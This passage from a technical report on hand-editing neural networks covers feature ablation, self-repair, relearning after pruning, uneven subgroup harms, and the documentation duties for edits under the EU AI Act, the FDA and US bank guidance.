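Removing the component of h = (3, 4) along v = (0, 1) gives (3, 0), which keeps the first number and erases whatever the second one represented. Since the model can't use the concept during training, it is less likely to learn new behaviour that depends on it. SHIFT, by contrast, removes features from a classifier that has already learned to use them.

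This made harmful answers about a tenth as common as they were after ordinary training on the same data, and the model still learned to write the insecure code. The result is better evidence for choosing concepts by hand than the biographies are, because a word filter could not have removed the fault. However, AI researchers judged the directions, and they already knew about the fault. A practical alternative would be to mix ordinary helpful conversations into the training data, which requires no inspection of the model.

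### Medical reports without radiologists

Expert knowledge should matter most in medicine, but a recent test on medical models used an algorithm to choose the features. In *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*, Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026) studied three models that write reports on chest X-rays. For each model, they found about 500 features per layer whose activity differed most between its worst and best reports. They then changed these features one at a time on 100 X-rays and counted the errors in the new reports with GREEN, a language model that compares each report with one by a radiologist.

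While each model wrote its reports, the researchers set the features that seemed to cause errors to zero and doubled those that seemed to prevent them, without changing the model's weights. On a combined measure of report quality, the three models improved by 5.4%, 7.2% and 17.0% over their unedited versions.

For RadVLM, the model with the smallest gain, the total number of errors went up:

| Significant errors in 3,314 reports | Before | After |
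|---|---|---|
| False findings | 5,305 | 6,417 |
| Missing findings | 7,888 | 7,234 |
| Wrong location | 1,040 | 1,208 |
| Wrong severity | 881 | 953 |
| Wrong or missing comparisons | 265 | 202 |
| Total | 15,379 | 16,014 |

The GREEN quality score could rise anyway because it divides the number of correct findings by the number of correct findings plus errors. Suppose a report has one correct finding and misses three, so it scores 1/4, or 25%. If the edited model recovers one of the missed findings but adds two false ones, the report has two correct findings and four errors, and its score rises to 2/6, or 33%.

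Nooralahzadeh and colleagues describe the change as more complete reporting, with some repetition of stock phrases. As with the sepsis edits, whether it's an improvement depends on how much harm a false finding does compared with a missed one, and a radiologist might well judge that differently for a collapsed lung than for a healed rib. This trade-off was common. In one layer, 80 of the 500 candidate features each reduced false findings but increased missed ones when switched off. Results also varied with the source of the X-rays. On a second collection, the same edits reduced RadVLM's total errors by 713.

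Nooralahzadeh and colleagues compared each edited model only with its unedited version and left comparisons with other ways of adjusting a model during use for later work. An instruction to mention every abnormality, however minor, might have produced much the same trade-off between missing and false findings.

### When several methods give the same result

Experiments on image classifiers raise the same problem. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, used a sparse autoencoder to edit classifiers that sort photographs into ten classes, such as churches and golf balls. An algorithm ranked the features by their average activation for each class, and Flovik used pictures to check what they represented. To weaken a feature permanently, SALVE shrinks the final-layer weights that it contributes to:

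new weight = old weight × max(0, 1 − α|c|)

Here c is the feature's contribution to the activation that the weight multiplies, and α is the strength of the edit. If the weight is 2 and c = 0.5, an α of 1 reduces the weight to 1 and an α of 2 reduces it to 0.

Suppressing the "church" feature brought accuracy on churches close to zero and barely affected the other classes. But ROME, which changes a model's weights based on a single example, did about as well, and so did steering the activations during use, which changes no weights. The task was too easy to show which method was better, since a developer can stop a classifier from answering "church" by deleting that answer from the final layer.

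SALVE was more informative about a feature that responded to towers in photographs of both churches and petrol pumps. Suppressing the feature lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but had almost no effect on accuracy for churches, presumably because the classifier had other ways to recognise a church. An expert could learn something from this about what the model relies on, even when a simpler method would fix the model just as well.

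### What a fair comparison would need

No published test seems to have asked doctors, lawyers or content moderators to edit a language model with a realistic fault and compared their edits with the best simple fixes. A convincing test would need a fault that no word filter or relabelling can fix.

Expert edits might beat simpler fixes in a model that reads doctors' notes and predicts which patients will need intensive care. Doctors who are already planning to transfer a patient tend to sound more worried, so the model learns to respond to their tone. It then does well on past records but is least useful for patients whose doctors haven't noticed anything wrong. Correcting the labels wouldn't help, because they are already correct. Deleting a few worried words wouldn't remove the signal either, because worry can also show in a note's length, its order or the tests it mentions.

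The automatic baseline would have to be strong. A language model could rewrite these notes in a neutral tone before training, much as the UNMASK system rewrites text to remove a suspicious pattern. Another language model could judge the same features as the doctors, and a control could remove the same number of features at random. Every version should be retrained in the same way, because retraining accounted for most of SHIFT's gain on the larger models.

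Each method should also get the same amount of expert time. Four hours of a doctor's time might go on any of these:

| Task | Time for each | Number in four hours |
|---|---|---|
| Judging features | 1 minute | 240 features |
| Labelling notes as worried or neutral | 30 seconds | 480 notes |
| Checking rewritten notes | 2 minutes | 120 notes |

The 480 labelled notes could be enough for last-layer retraining if they included some notes expressing worry about patients who recovered without intensive care. Editing based on doctors' judgements of features would therefore have to work better than retraining on notes that doctors labelled in the same four hours.

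Some of the doctors in each group should start without knowing what the fault is, and the time they spend finding it should count towards the four hours. This would test the one advantage Marks still claimed for SHIFT over deleting words. The researchers would keep a separate set of notes hidden until all the methods were final. That set would include enough calmly written notes about patients who later became very ill to compare the methods on those patients.

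## Whether removing a unit removes what it did

A doctor can pick the right unit and still be wrong about what the edit did. The unit may have had a second, useful function, or the network may still respond to the drain through other parts. A test run straight after the edit can easily miss both problems, and some damage appears only after more training or more edits.

### Units with several functions

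In *Edit Less, Achieve More*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that LLaMA2-7B, an older language model, uses to answer exam questions. They used four sets of questions, covering biology and chemistry at high school and college level, and scored each neuron by how much boosting its output raised the probability of the right answer. Some neurons mattered for only one set, some for both sets in a subject, and some for all four. The last group, which they call general neurons, was the largest.

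They then switched off the highest-scoring neurons of each kind and tested the model on college biology, where it had scored 37.5%. Without ten neurons specific to college biology, its accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points, and without fifty it fell by about 6. Without ten general neurons, its accuracy fell to 4.17%, and without fifty it fell to 0.69%.

Guessing would give 25% on these questions, so forgetting biology can't explain a score of 4.17%. The model had started producing brackets, stray words and corrupted symbols instead of usable answers. Yet an editor who looked only at biology questions would have seen those ten neurons respond strongly and might well have labelled them "biology".

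These were the highest-scoring neurons in one model, so most edits would do far less harm. But milder harm could easily occur in a hospital. A unit that responds to any thin tube might help a network detect both chest drains and misplaced feeding tubes. If a radiologist switches it off and tests the network only on collapsed lungs, the edit may look like a complete success even if the network has become worse at detecting misplaced feeding tubes.

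### Two units that carry the same signal

Suppose the X-ray network has two units, A and B, that both respond to chest drains. For the patient whose lung has healed but who still has a drain in, each unit outputs 0.9. The next layer adds the two outputs but caps the total at 1, so that

score for "collapsed" = 4 × min(1, A + B)

The score for "not collapsed" is 3, as in the first example.

| Units switched off | Capped total | Score for "collapsed" | Fall in score | Probability of a collapsed lung |
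|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4 | | 73% |
| A | 0.9 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 65% |
| B | 0.9 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 65% |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5% |

Removing either unit alone lowers the score by 0.4, so together they seem to account for 0.8. Removing both lowers it by 4. The other 3.2 is lost only when both are removed, so testing each unit alone can't reveal it.

A radiologist who switches off A will still see the false alarm, and may conclude that A wasn't the drain detector and switch it back on. If the radiologist leaves A off and then switches off B too, the score falls by another 3.6, so B looks nine times as important as A, although the two are identical.

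If each unit's output were 1, removing either one alone would change nothing, just like removing a unit that the network never uses. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that any score based only on measurements of single units in the intact network can give a dormant backup and an irrelevant unit the same value.

### How much language models compensate

Language models compensate for missing parts in a similar way, which researchers call self-repair. Gong and colleagues studied a well-known case in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. Given text in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, the model has to supply the name "Mary". Three attention heads do much of the copying of that name to the output.

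The intact model scored the right name 2.57 higher than the wrong one. Removing all three heads lowered this margin only to 2.29, because eight backup heads roughly tripled their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers removed the three heads but held the backups at their original outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57. Removing the three heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

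The effect can be larger in bigger models. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a seven-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts, then measured how the later layers responded. The effect was strongest when they replaced a middle layer's output: the later layers restored about 70% of the score that the model's preferred word had lost. Measuring only the change in the final output would therefore have captured about 30% of that layer's direct contribution.

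Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same thing for single attention heads on ordinary text. In their example, if a head adds 0.5 to the score of the right word and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair has made up the other 0.3. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from word to word, and removing a head sometimes improved the prediction.

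Some self-repair comes from the way language models rescale their activations, rather than from backups. Before producing an answer, a model divides its activations by a measure of their overall size. Removing a head usually makes the activations smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains counts for more. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this may explain about 30% of self-repair, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

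Some compensation also comes from parts that were already offsetting the removed one. Suppose one unit adds 1 to a score and a later unit always cancels 70% of that. Removing the first unit also removes the cancellation, so the score falls by only 0.3, even though no backup has switched on.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general works like this. They tested four language models that judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the signal behind the verdict. Instead of only switching those neurons off, the researchers changed the signal in steps and measured how 81 later parts of the models responded. They described each response with a straight line:

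contribution = own + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the signal, which is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the neurons no longer distinguish true from false, and −1 when they give the opposite signal. "Own" is what the later part contributes when λ is 0. A negative γ means the part opposes the signal. Of the 81 parts, 68 responded reliably, 52 of them by opposing the signal and 16 by reinforcing it. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the responses at two strengths in between, with a typical error of 9% of each part's range.

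Rushing and Nanda had thought self-repair was unlikely to follow simple rules. Both results may be right, because Rushing and Nanda used general text, while Ahmad and colleagues used a single task and picked parts whose weights already linked them to words for truth and falsehood.

### How quickly a pruned concept returns

Self-repair happens without any change to the remaining weights. Further training can also rebuild what an edit removed. CBDebug is meant to reduce this risk by changing the training data first.

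Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, measured how fast this can happen. They trained small language models to find the names of people, places and organisations in news text. They then ranked the neurons by how strongly they responded to place names, pruned the top half and retrained the model on the same task. For one of the models, DistilGPT2, they also tried pruning half of the neurons at random. The table shows F1 for all kinds of name:

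| Stage | DistilBERT, place neurons pruned | DistilGPT2, place neurons pruned | DistilGPT2, random neurons pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After pruning | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| After 2 epochs of retraining | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| After 8 epochs of retraining | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT lost almost all of its ability, then regained nearly all of it in two passes through the training data, fewer than the three it had originally needed to learn the task. DistilGPT2 is a less convincing case because pruning its place neurons did less damage than pruning random ones. The task may not have depended much on the neurons selected by the ranking.

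In DistilBERT, the neurons most strongly linked to place names were originally concentrated in the last layer. After retraining, they were most common two layers earlier. One neuron that had responded to words such as "Bronze" and "Egyptian" responded to "Maltese" and "Malaysian" as well after eight epochs. Relearning can therefore leave a network with more units that have several functions, which makes the next edit riskier.

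It isn't surprising that the models relearned place names, because the training data still rewarded them for it. X-ray data would likewise reward a model for relearning to detect chest drains. Retraining only the final layer can't build a new drain detector, but it can give B more weight if the radiologist removed A and missed B.

### Damage that average accuracy hides

An edit or a round of pruning can also do most of its damage to a few kinds of case. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 networks at each of several levels of pruning on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They counted the classes whose accuracy changed by significantly more or less than the average:

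| Weights pruned | Overall accuracy | Classes affected differently from the average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | |
| 30% | 76.46% | 68 |
| 50% | 75.87% | 170 |
| 70% | 75.02% | 372 |
| 90% | 72.60% | 637 |

About 50 classes would pass this significance test by chance, so the 68 at the lightest level are weak evidence. The later figures are much harder to explain by chance. Some classes did better than the average, but the losses were larger and more concentrated than the gains.

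The researchers also asked 85 people to look at photographs, including some that heavily pruned networks usually classified differently from unpruned ones. Of the photographs classified differently, 20% had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of the others, and 59% showed several objects, compared with 40%. So some of the apparent forgetting was disagreement about photographs that have no single right answer.

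That explanation doesn't cover the results in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues, 2020). The networks in this study decided whether celebrities had blond hair. Pruning 95% of the weights lowered overall accuracy only from 94.73% to 93.39%, but the extra errors fell unevenly:

| Group | False positive rate before pruning | Relative rise in false positives | Relative rise in all errors |
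|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.73% | 12.7% | 24.6% |
| Women | 4.12% | 6.3% | 24.7% |
| Men | 0.93% | 49.5% | 24.5% |
| Younger men | 0.81% | 5.4% | 8.0% |
| Older men | 1.12% | 101.9% | 49.1% |

A false positive here is someone the network wrongly labels blond. The rate for older men doubled, but only from about 1.1% to 2.3%. Total errors rose by almost the same proportion for men and women, so a check by gender alone would have missed the group that pruning hurt most. Hooker and colleagues link the pattern to rarity in the training data, where blond women made up 14% of the images and blond men 0.85%.

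Holste, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Pruning Impact Long-Tailed Multi-Label Medical Image Classifiers?*, pruned networks that detect around 20 kinds of diseases and other findings on chest X-rays. The most common appeared in more than 70,000 training images and the rarest in fewer than 100. Average performance didn't drop significantly until they had removed 60% to 65% of the weights, but performance on the rarer diseases tended to fall earlier and more severely. The correlation between how common a disease was and how much pruning it took to cut its score by a fifth was 0.93 on one of their two image collections and 0.61 on the other.

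The average can even improve while one group does worse. Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026), in *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, removed layers from the part of a speech recognition system that processes sound, then retrained the part that connects it to a language model. The table shows the percentage of words the system got wrong:

| Layers removed | All speakers | Asian speakers | Black speakers |
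|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6 | 13.7 | 27.2 |
| 2 of 32 | 21.1 | 13.1 | 28.1 |
| 8 of 32 | 37.6 | 26.5 | 51.0 |

After the first removal, the error rate rose significantly only for Black speakers. After the last, the gap between the two groups had grown from 13.5 to 24.5 percentage points. Both error rates had nearly doubled, so the relative gap hardly changed, but a system that gets half of someone's words wrong is of little use to them. The researchers trained each version only once, so the small changes after the first removal are less certain than the large ones later.

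Uneven damage also affects reasoning. In *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling* (2026), a pruned language model solved 63.3% of problems from AIME, an American maths competition, at least once in repeated attempts. The share would have been 92.1% if pruning had made every problem harder by the same factor, but some problems became much harder than others.

All these studies used automatic pruning, usually on a much larger scale than an expert edit. Switching off one unit will rarely do as much damage overall, but the effect can be just as concentrated, as with the waterfall unit described earlier.

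### What happens after many edits

The damage can also build up when people keep editing the same model. Liu and colleagues tested this on LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, a newer language model, with edits that replace one fact with another. They compared AlphaEdit, an existing method that changes whole layers, with their own method, NMKE, which uses a mask to change only the neurons most relevant to the fact. "Success" is how often the edited model gave the new answer, and "unrelated answers kept" is how often its answers to unrelated questions stayed the same.

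| Edits made | AlphaEdit, success | AlphaEdit, unrelated answers kept | NMKE, success | NMKE, unrelated answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 97% | 93% | 95% |
| 100 | 99% | 86% | 95% | 86% |
| 500 | 96% | 71% | 96% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 93% | 58% | 95% | 77% |
| 1,500 | 62% | 14% | 94% | 74% |
| 2,000 | 32% | 6% | 94% | 71% |

After 1,000 edits with AlphaEdit, the model still did well on the edited facts, but 42% of its answers to unrelated questions had changed. After 1,500 edits, it scored zero on tests of school maths and programming. ROME, an older method, failed much sooner, with its success rate falling from 96% after 10 edits to 10% after 100. Limiting the changes to relevant neurons, as NMKE does, helped a great deal, but 29% of the unrelated answers had still changed by the end.

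These edits write new facts into the weights, whereas an expert's mask only removes things, so the numbers don't apply to a radiologist who switches off 20 units. But the radiologist has a related problem, because if several units share a useful function, each removal can pass its own test until the last of those units is removed. If A and B had detected the edge of the lung instead of the drain, removing the second would have done nine times as much harm as removing the first.

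### Better measurements and finer features

Supporters of editing can reply that people can measure these effects and allow for them. Gong and colleagues look for backups by removing the suspected parts first and then checking which other parts have become more important. In the example, B would stand out because removing it does far more damage once A is off, while removing an irrelevant unit does none either way. This method reached an AUC of 0.941 for the eight known backups in GPT-2 small, compared with 0.665 for the best score based on the intact model. It was much less precise elsewhere. Its rankings agreed with directly measured repair in 11 of 12 tests on several mechanisms, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

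Work by Ahmad and colleagues suggests that some compensation may be predictable before anyone removes a unit. They found a rank correlation of 0.73 between how closely a later part's weights lined up with the main neurons' output and how strongly that part responded.

Developers can also reduce some kinds of uneven damage when they choose what to prune. *Debias-SparseGPT* (2026) presents a method that compares pairs of inputs to determine which weights to remove and how to adjust the rest. On nine language models, the method improved results on two tests of social bias without making the models worse at predicting text or at other tasks. Those tests don't cover rare diseases, and developers have to supply the pairs of inputs, so the method wouldn't protect a group they hadn't thought of.

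Sparse autoencoder features should help most with units that have several functions, and in the test on biographies, removing features worked better than removing neurons. But a feature can also serve more than one class. When Flovik suppressed the tower feature that churches and petrol pumps shared, accuracy on chain saws rose slightly, which would have been hard to predict from pictures of towers. On a dataset with 100 classes instead of ten, more classes shared their main features and the side effects were larger.

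Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, describes a method for removing objects such as birds from the output of an image generator. The method searches for the smallest set of features from which a simple classifier can detect the object almost as well as from all of them. Setting these features to zero may not be enough, because other features may still carry information about the object. The method therefore trains a second classifier on the original activations and, if necessary, pushes the chosen features below zero until that classifier detects the object in at most 5% of the places where it did before. Later parts of the generator, or the user's text prompt, can still bring the object back, so Baker judges the removal by the finished images.

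Finer features therefore seem to reduce the first problem without solving the others. In the tests by Ahmad and colleagues, the parts that compensated included single neurons and directions calculated from the weights. An expert who removes a perfectly clean "chest drain" feature would still need to check whether the rest of the network compensates for its loss.

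## What an edit record should contain

Backup units, relearned concepts and damage to rare cases may become apparent only months after an edit, when the expert who made it has left. Whoever investigates then needs to know what the expert changed, what evidence the change was based on, and how the model behaved before it. Two of the tools described earlier, GAM Changer and ViNNPruner, already record some of this information.

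### How two editing tools keep their history

GAM Changer's history works like Git, which software developers use to keep old versions of their code. When a user accepts an edit, the tool saves a commit containing a copy of the model's weights, the time, a unique identifier and a message. The tool drafts the message to describe the edit, and the user can add the reason for it. Users can return to any earlier commit. They must examine and confirm all their edits before saving the finished model, and the tool then saves the history with it.

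One data scientist who tried the tool, and had worried about how easy it was to misuse, told Wang and colleagues that the history would be useful when writing the documentation that auditors review at their company. Another participant put their name at the end of each message, as their employer's rules for Git required. That's a good habit, because a commit has no separate field for the editor's name. The confirmation step doesn't require a second person, so an editor can approve their own work. Wang and colleagues accept that these features can't stop people from overfitting a model, adding bias or deliberately manipulating its predictions, and they call for more research on how to audit edits.

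ViNNPruner gives each pruning step its own card, which shows a diagram of the network, its accuracy and loss, and how much the user has pruned. The cards form a timeline, and Schlegel and colleagues intended them to make pruning easier to retrace and repeat. Users can return to an earlier card, but can also delete the card for an unsuccessful step.

### What a deleted attempt hides

GAM Changer can also leave failed attempts out of its history. It updates the accuracy figures as the user works on an edit, before the user accepts or discards it. Someone could try 20 shapes for one curve, check the accuracy of each and accept the best, and the history would show only one successful edit.

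If none of the 20 shapes made any real difference, and the test had a 5% chance of mistaking a useless edit for an improvement, the chance that at least one would pass is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

treating the tests as independent. An auditor who saw only the winner would think the risk of a false result was 5%. With all 20 on record, the auditor could demand a result that chance would produce only 0.25% of the time (5% divided by 20), which keeps the overall risk at or below 5%.

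Failed attempts are also worth recording because they can contain useful information about the network. In the earlier example of drain detectors A and B, a radiologist might switch off A, see little change and delete the record. A colleague who switched off B a year later would also see little change. If the first attempt were still on record, the colleague would have a reason to try switching off both together.

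The main reason to delete cards is to clear space on the screen, which ViNNPruner's users can already do by minimising them. Storage is a more serious problem for large models. A language model with seven billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so full copies of 20 attempts would need about 280 gigabytes. To save space, a record can store the original model once and, for each attempt, only the mask and any retraining settings.

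### A complete record for one edit

The record below describes an invented edit to an invented chest X-ray model. A radiologist suspects that two features in the final layer respond to chest drains. The percentages in the "measured effect" row come from 1,000 X-rays that were not used to choose the edit. Of these, 500 show a collapsed lung, 400 of them with a drain, and 500 show healthy lungs, 100 of them with a drain.

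| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Fingerprints before | Weights 7c1e…90, mask 02bd…4f, code 5a77…e3 |
| Fingerprints after | Weights e4d0…1b, mask 91c6…a8, code 5a77…e3 |
| Exact change | Mask values for features 212 and 388 go from 1 to 0 for both classes; final layer retrained for 10 epochs, all other layers frozen |
| Order | After automatic pruning of 20% of channels; no pruning since |
| Random seeds | 17 for the released version; 18 and 19 for two repeats; software versions attached |
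| Evidence shown to the expert | The 20 training X-rays that activated each feature most; 37 of the 40 show a drain |
| Reason | Doctors here insert drains after diagnosing a collapsed lung, so a drain can't help to diagnose one |
| Predicted effect, written before the test | False alarms on healthy patients with drains fall below 15%; missed collapsed lungs without drains fall below 25%; no change for healthy patients without drains |
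| Measured effect | False alarms with drains: 39% to 13%. Missed without drains: 42% to 21%. Missed with drains: 4% to 14%. False alarms without drains: 3% to 8% |
| Rejected attempts | Feature 212 alone: almost no effect. Both features without retraining: too many missed collapsed lungs with drains |
| Approver | A second radiologist, who accepts more errors overall because an untreated collapsed lung is the most dangerous case to miss |
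| Way back | Reload the old weights and mask; a trial run reproduced the old scores on 50 X-rays |

The record should include the prediction because people easily invent explanations afterwards, as the German intensive care team did for its model's curves. Here the radiologist was right about patients with drains and untreated patients, but wrong about healthy patients without drains, among whom false alarms rose from 12 to 32. Nobody would expect switching off a drain detector to affect patients without drains, so an investigator would look at the retraining, which may have made the network too likely to report a collapsed lung.

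The total number of errors also rose, from 109 to 122. The approver's note shows that someone noticed the increase and accepted it. Without the note, a later developer might take the lower accuracy for a mistake and undo the edit.

The reason recorded for an edit should include a fact that someone can check. If the entry just said "spurious feature", nobody could tell when the edit had stopped making sense. The asthma edit to the pneumonia model depended on hospitals sending patients with asthma straight to intensive care. If hospitals stopped doing this, new patient records would no longer contain the misleading pattern, and developers who retrained the model would need to reconsider the edit. The edit record could therefore list a change in this hospital practice as a trigger for review.

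The record should include the pictures the expert saw, so that people can later check whether they were misleading, as they were for the GAN's supposed sofa unit. It should also include any warning the expert received about a likely fault, since a warning can affect what people notice.

Random seeds are the starting numbers for a program's random choices, such as the order of the training data. Another team with the same seed, data and software should be able to repeat the retraining, though differences between computers can still change the result slightly. Two repeats with other seeds show whether the improvement depended on luck.

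Reversing the edit requires the old weights. Turning the features back on doesn't undo the retraining, so it would produce a third model that nobody had tested. In the toy network from the beginning, retraining raised the weight on the lung edge from 1 to 3. If the radiologist then turned the drain feature back on, the false alarm on the healed patient would return to 73%, but the untreated patient's probability would stay at 73% instead of going back to 27%.

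### Fingerprints, versions and signatures

A fingerprint, usually called a hash, is a short code that a program calculates from a whole file. SHA-256, a common standard, produces 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same code, and making two different files with the same code is thought to be impractical. If the fingerprint of a hospital's model matches the one in the record, the hospital is almost certainly using the file that the record describes.

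The fingerprint can't show how large an edit was. Changing the drain's weight from 4 to 3.999 alters the fingerprint as completely as changing it from 4 to 0. To check the "exact change" field, an auditor needs both versions of the model so they can subtract one set of weights from the other. For the invented edit, the differences should be zero everywhere except in the final layer.

It also matters which files the fingerprint covers. If the mask is in a separate file, an expert can switch off 100 features and change how the model behaves while the fingerprint of the weights file stays the same. That's why the invented record has separate fingerprints for the weights, the mask and the code that applies it. Saving identical weights in a different file format, on the other hand, gives a new fingerprint without changing any predictions.

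Git handles files of many gigabytes poorly, so developers often add tools such as Git LFS or DVC. These store the large files elsewhere and keep each one's fingerprint in a small text file in Git. Git also calculates each commit's identifier partly from the previous one's. If someone removes or rewrites an old commit, all the later identifiers change, and anyone who kept a copy of the latest identifier can tell. A hospital could send that identifier to an outside auditor after each edit. The auditor could then detect later tampering, but not a failed attempt that nobody recorded.

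A digital signature adds evidence about who approved the file. The signer's computer combines the fingerprint with a secret key, and anyone can check the result with the matching public key. The Sigstore service can link a signature to an account, such as an email address, and enter it in a public log. The log entry gives outside evidence of when the person signed.

A valid signature shows that someone with access to the key or account signed this exact file and that the file hasn't changed since. It doesn't show that the signer looked at any X-rays, that features 212 and 388 really detect drains, or that the edit helps patients. It also doesn't prove that the hospital is using the signed model, unless the hospital's software checks the signature every time it loads the file.

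### Documentation under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, has detailed documentation rules for systems it classes as high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The chest X-ray model would normally belong to the second group.

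The European Commission's *Article 11*, which includes the 2026 amendments, requires the provider (usually the company that develops and sells the system) to write the technical documentation before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date. Smaller companies can use a simplified form. The law firm Hogan Lovells adds that providers must keep the documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market.

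The required contents are in the European Commission's *Annex IV*, and several of them match parts of an edit record:

| Part of the edit record | Closest item in Annex IV |
|---|---|
| Fingerprints | The system's version and how it relates to earlier versions |
| Exact change and order | Development steps, including changes to pre-trained systems; relevant changes over the system's lifetime |
| Reason | The rationale and assumptions behind key design choices |
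| Measured effect | Test logs and signed, dated test reports; accuracy for specific groups of people |
| Approver | Signatures of the people responsible, on test reports |
| Evidence shown, predicted effect, way back | No specific item |
| Rejected attempts | No specific item, though test logs might include them |

So a provider would have to describe a manual edit if it counted as a key design choice or a relevant change. But the annex doesn't mention individual units or weights, and it doesn't define "relevant". A provider could probably write "improved robustness to treatment devices" and argue that this was enough, but an auditor couldn't reconstruct the edit from that.

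### When an edit counts as a substantial modification

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, it has to pass a conformity assessment, which checks whether it meets the Act's requirements. An expert edit made before then is part of development. One made afterwards might require a new assessment if it is a "substantial modification". The European Commission's *Article 3* defines this as a change that the original assessment didn't foresee or plan, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the purpose the system was assessed for.

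The definition doesn't depend on how many weights change. Masking one feature could qualify if it made the system fail a requirement, and retraining the whole network might not if the provider had planned it. The invented edit doesn't change the model's purpose, but it changes the error rate in all four groups, and accuracy is one of the Act's requirements. The definition doesn't make clear whether this "affects" compliance, since accuracy improves for the worst group but falls on average.

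*Recital 128*, an explanatory passage from the Act's introduction, describes an exception for systems that continue to learn after they go on the market. Changes to such a system don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and the assessment covered them. The passage describes automatic adaptation, so it doesn't obviously apply to a radiologist choosing features by hand. But the Act's definition of a substantial change excludes any change foreseen or planned in the original assessment, which could include a manual edit. So a provider who expects to make such edits has good reason to describe them in the first assessment. Annex IV already includes a place for planned changes.

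*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the European think tank CERRE, discusses similar borderline cases. In one, a company's HR department uses the vendor's settings to change how a recruitment system weighs applicants and to lower its shortlist cut-off. The risks may change even though the code and training data stay the same. In another, the provider of a system that predicts surgical risk recalibrates it under a plan agreed in advance. The new version is more accurate for elderly patients, but two other hospital systems use its scores and may now receive inputs outside the range their developers tested. Each system might pass its own review even if the hospital as a whole became less safe. An edit record should therefore also list any other systems that use the model's output.

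As of June 2026, the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. CERRE points out that the first conformity assessment is the reference point for judging later changes, so providers can choose how widely to define it.

### When a hospital edits a model it bought

A hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk model can become its new provider, with all of a provider's duties. Under the 2026 amendments, the original provider must then supply technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and enough technical access for testing and validation. That would help a hospital edit a model safely, but the list doesn't explicitly include the training X-rays, which the hospital might need to retrain the final layer after masking a feature.

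The rules for older systems could discourage repairs. If a manufacturer starts selling the chest X-ray model before 2 August 2028, the high-risk rules will apply only if the manufacturer makes significant changes to the design on or after that date. (Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.) The European Union doesn't define a "significant" design change in these amendments, so it's uncertain whether masking two features and retraining one layer would count. A manufacturer that found the drain problem in 2029 might leave it unfixed to avoid a full conformity assessment.

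The documentation duties for medical devices may change, because the amendments allow the Commission to limit some of the Act's requirements where other product laws already give equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the details.

### Changes agreed in advance with the FDA

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of AI medical devices submit a predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer can then make the changes covered by the plan without a new marketing application for each one, though some modifications still require one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The current final guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). The plan should include the planned modifications, the methods for developing,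 validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*).

This suits scheduled retraining better than expert editing, because an expert often discovers a fault that nobody had predicted. But a manufacturer could plan for a type of edit without knowing which features it would affect. An invented plan might look like this:

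| Part of the plan | Invented content |
|---|---|
| Modification | Switch off up to five final-layer features that respond to treatment devices, then retrain that layer |
| Method | Two radiologists judge the features separately; developers test the result on new X-rays from three hospitals |
| Impact | Release the edit only if accuracy is at least 75% in all four groups |

The invented edit would meet the accuracy limit, since its accuracy for the worst group was 79%, and its record would help show whether the manufacturer had followed the plan. It's harder to predict whether the FDA would accept a plan that leaves the choice of features to later human judgement. A plan that let experts remove "any feature that seems inappropriate" would give the FDA very little to assess beforehand.

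### Guidance for US banks

In April 2026, US banking regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It isn't binding, and regulators won't criticise a bank just for departing from it, but they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

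The guidance covers statistical models and AI that isn't generative or agentic, so it would apply to a loan model like the one in the GAM Changer study. Because it excludes generative AI, it's unclear whether it covers some edits, such as SHIFT's edits to a classifier built on a language model. KPMG (2026) reported in April that the regulators planned to request information on AI models, including generative and agentic ones.

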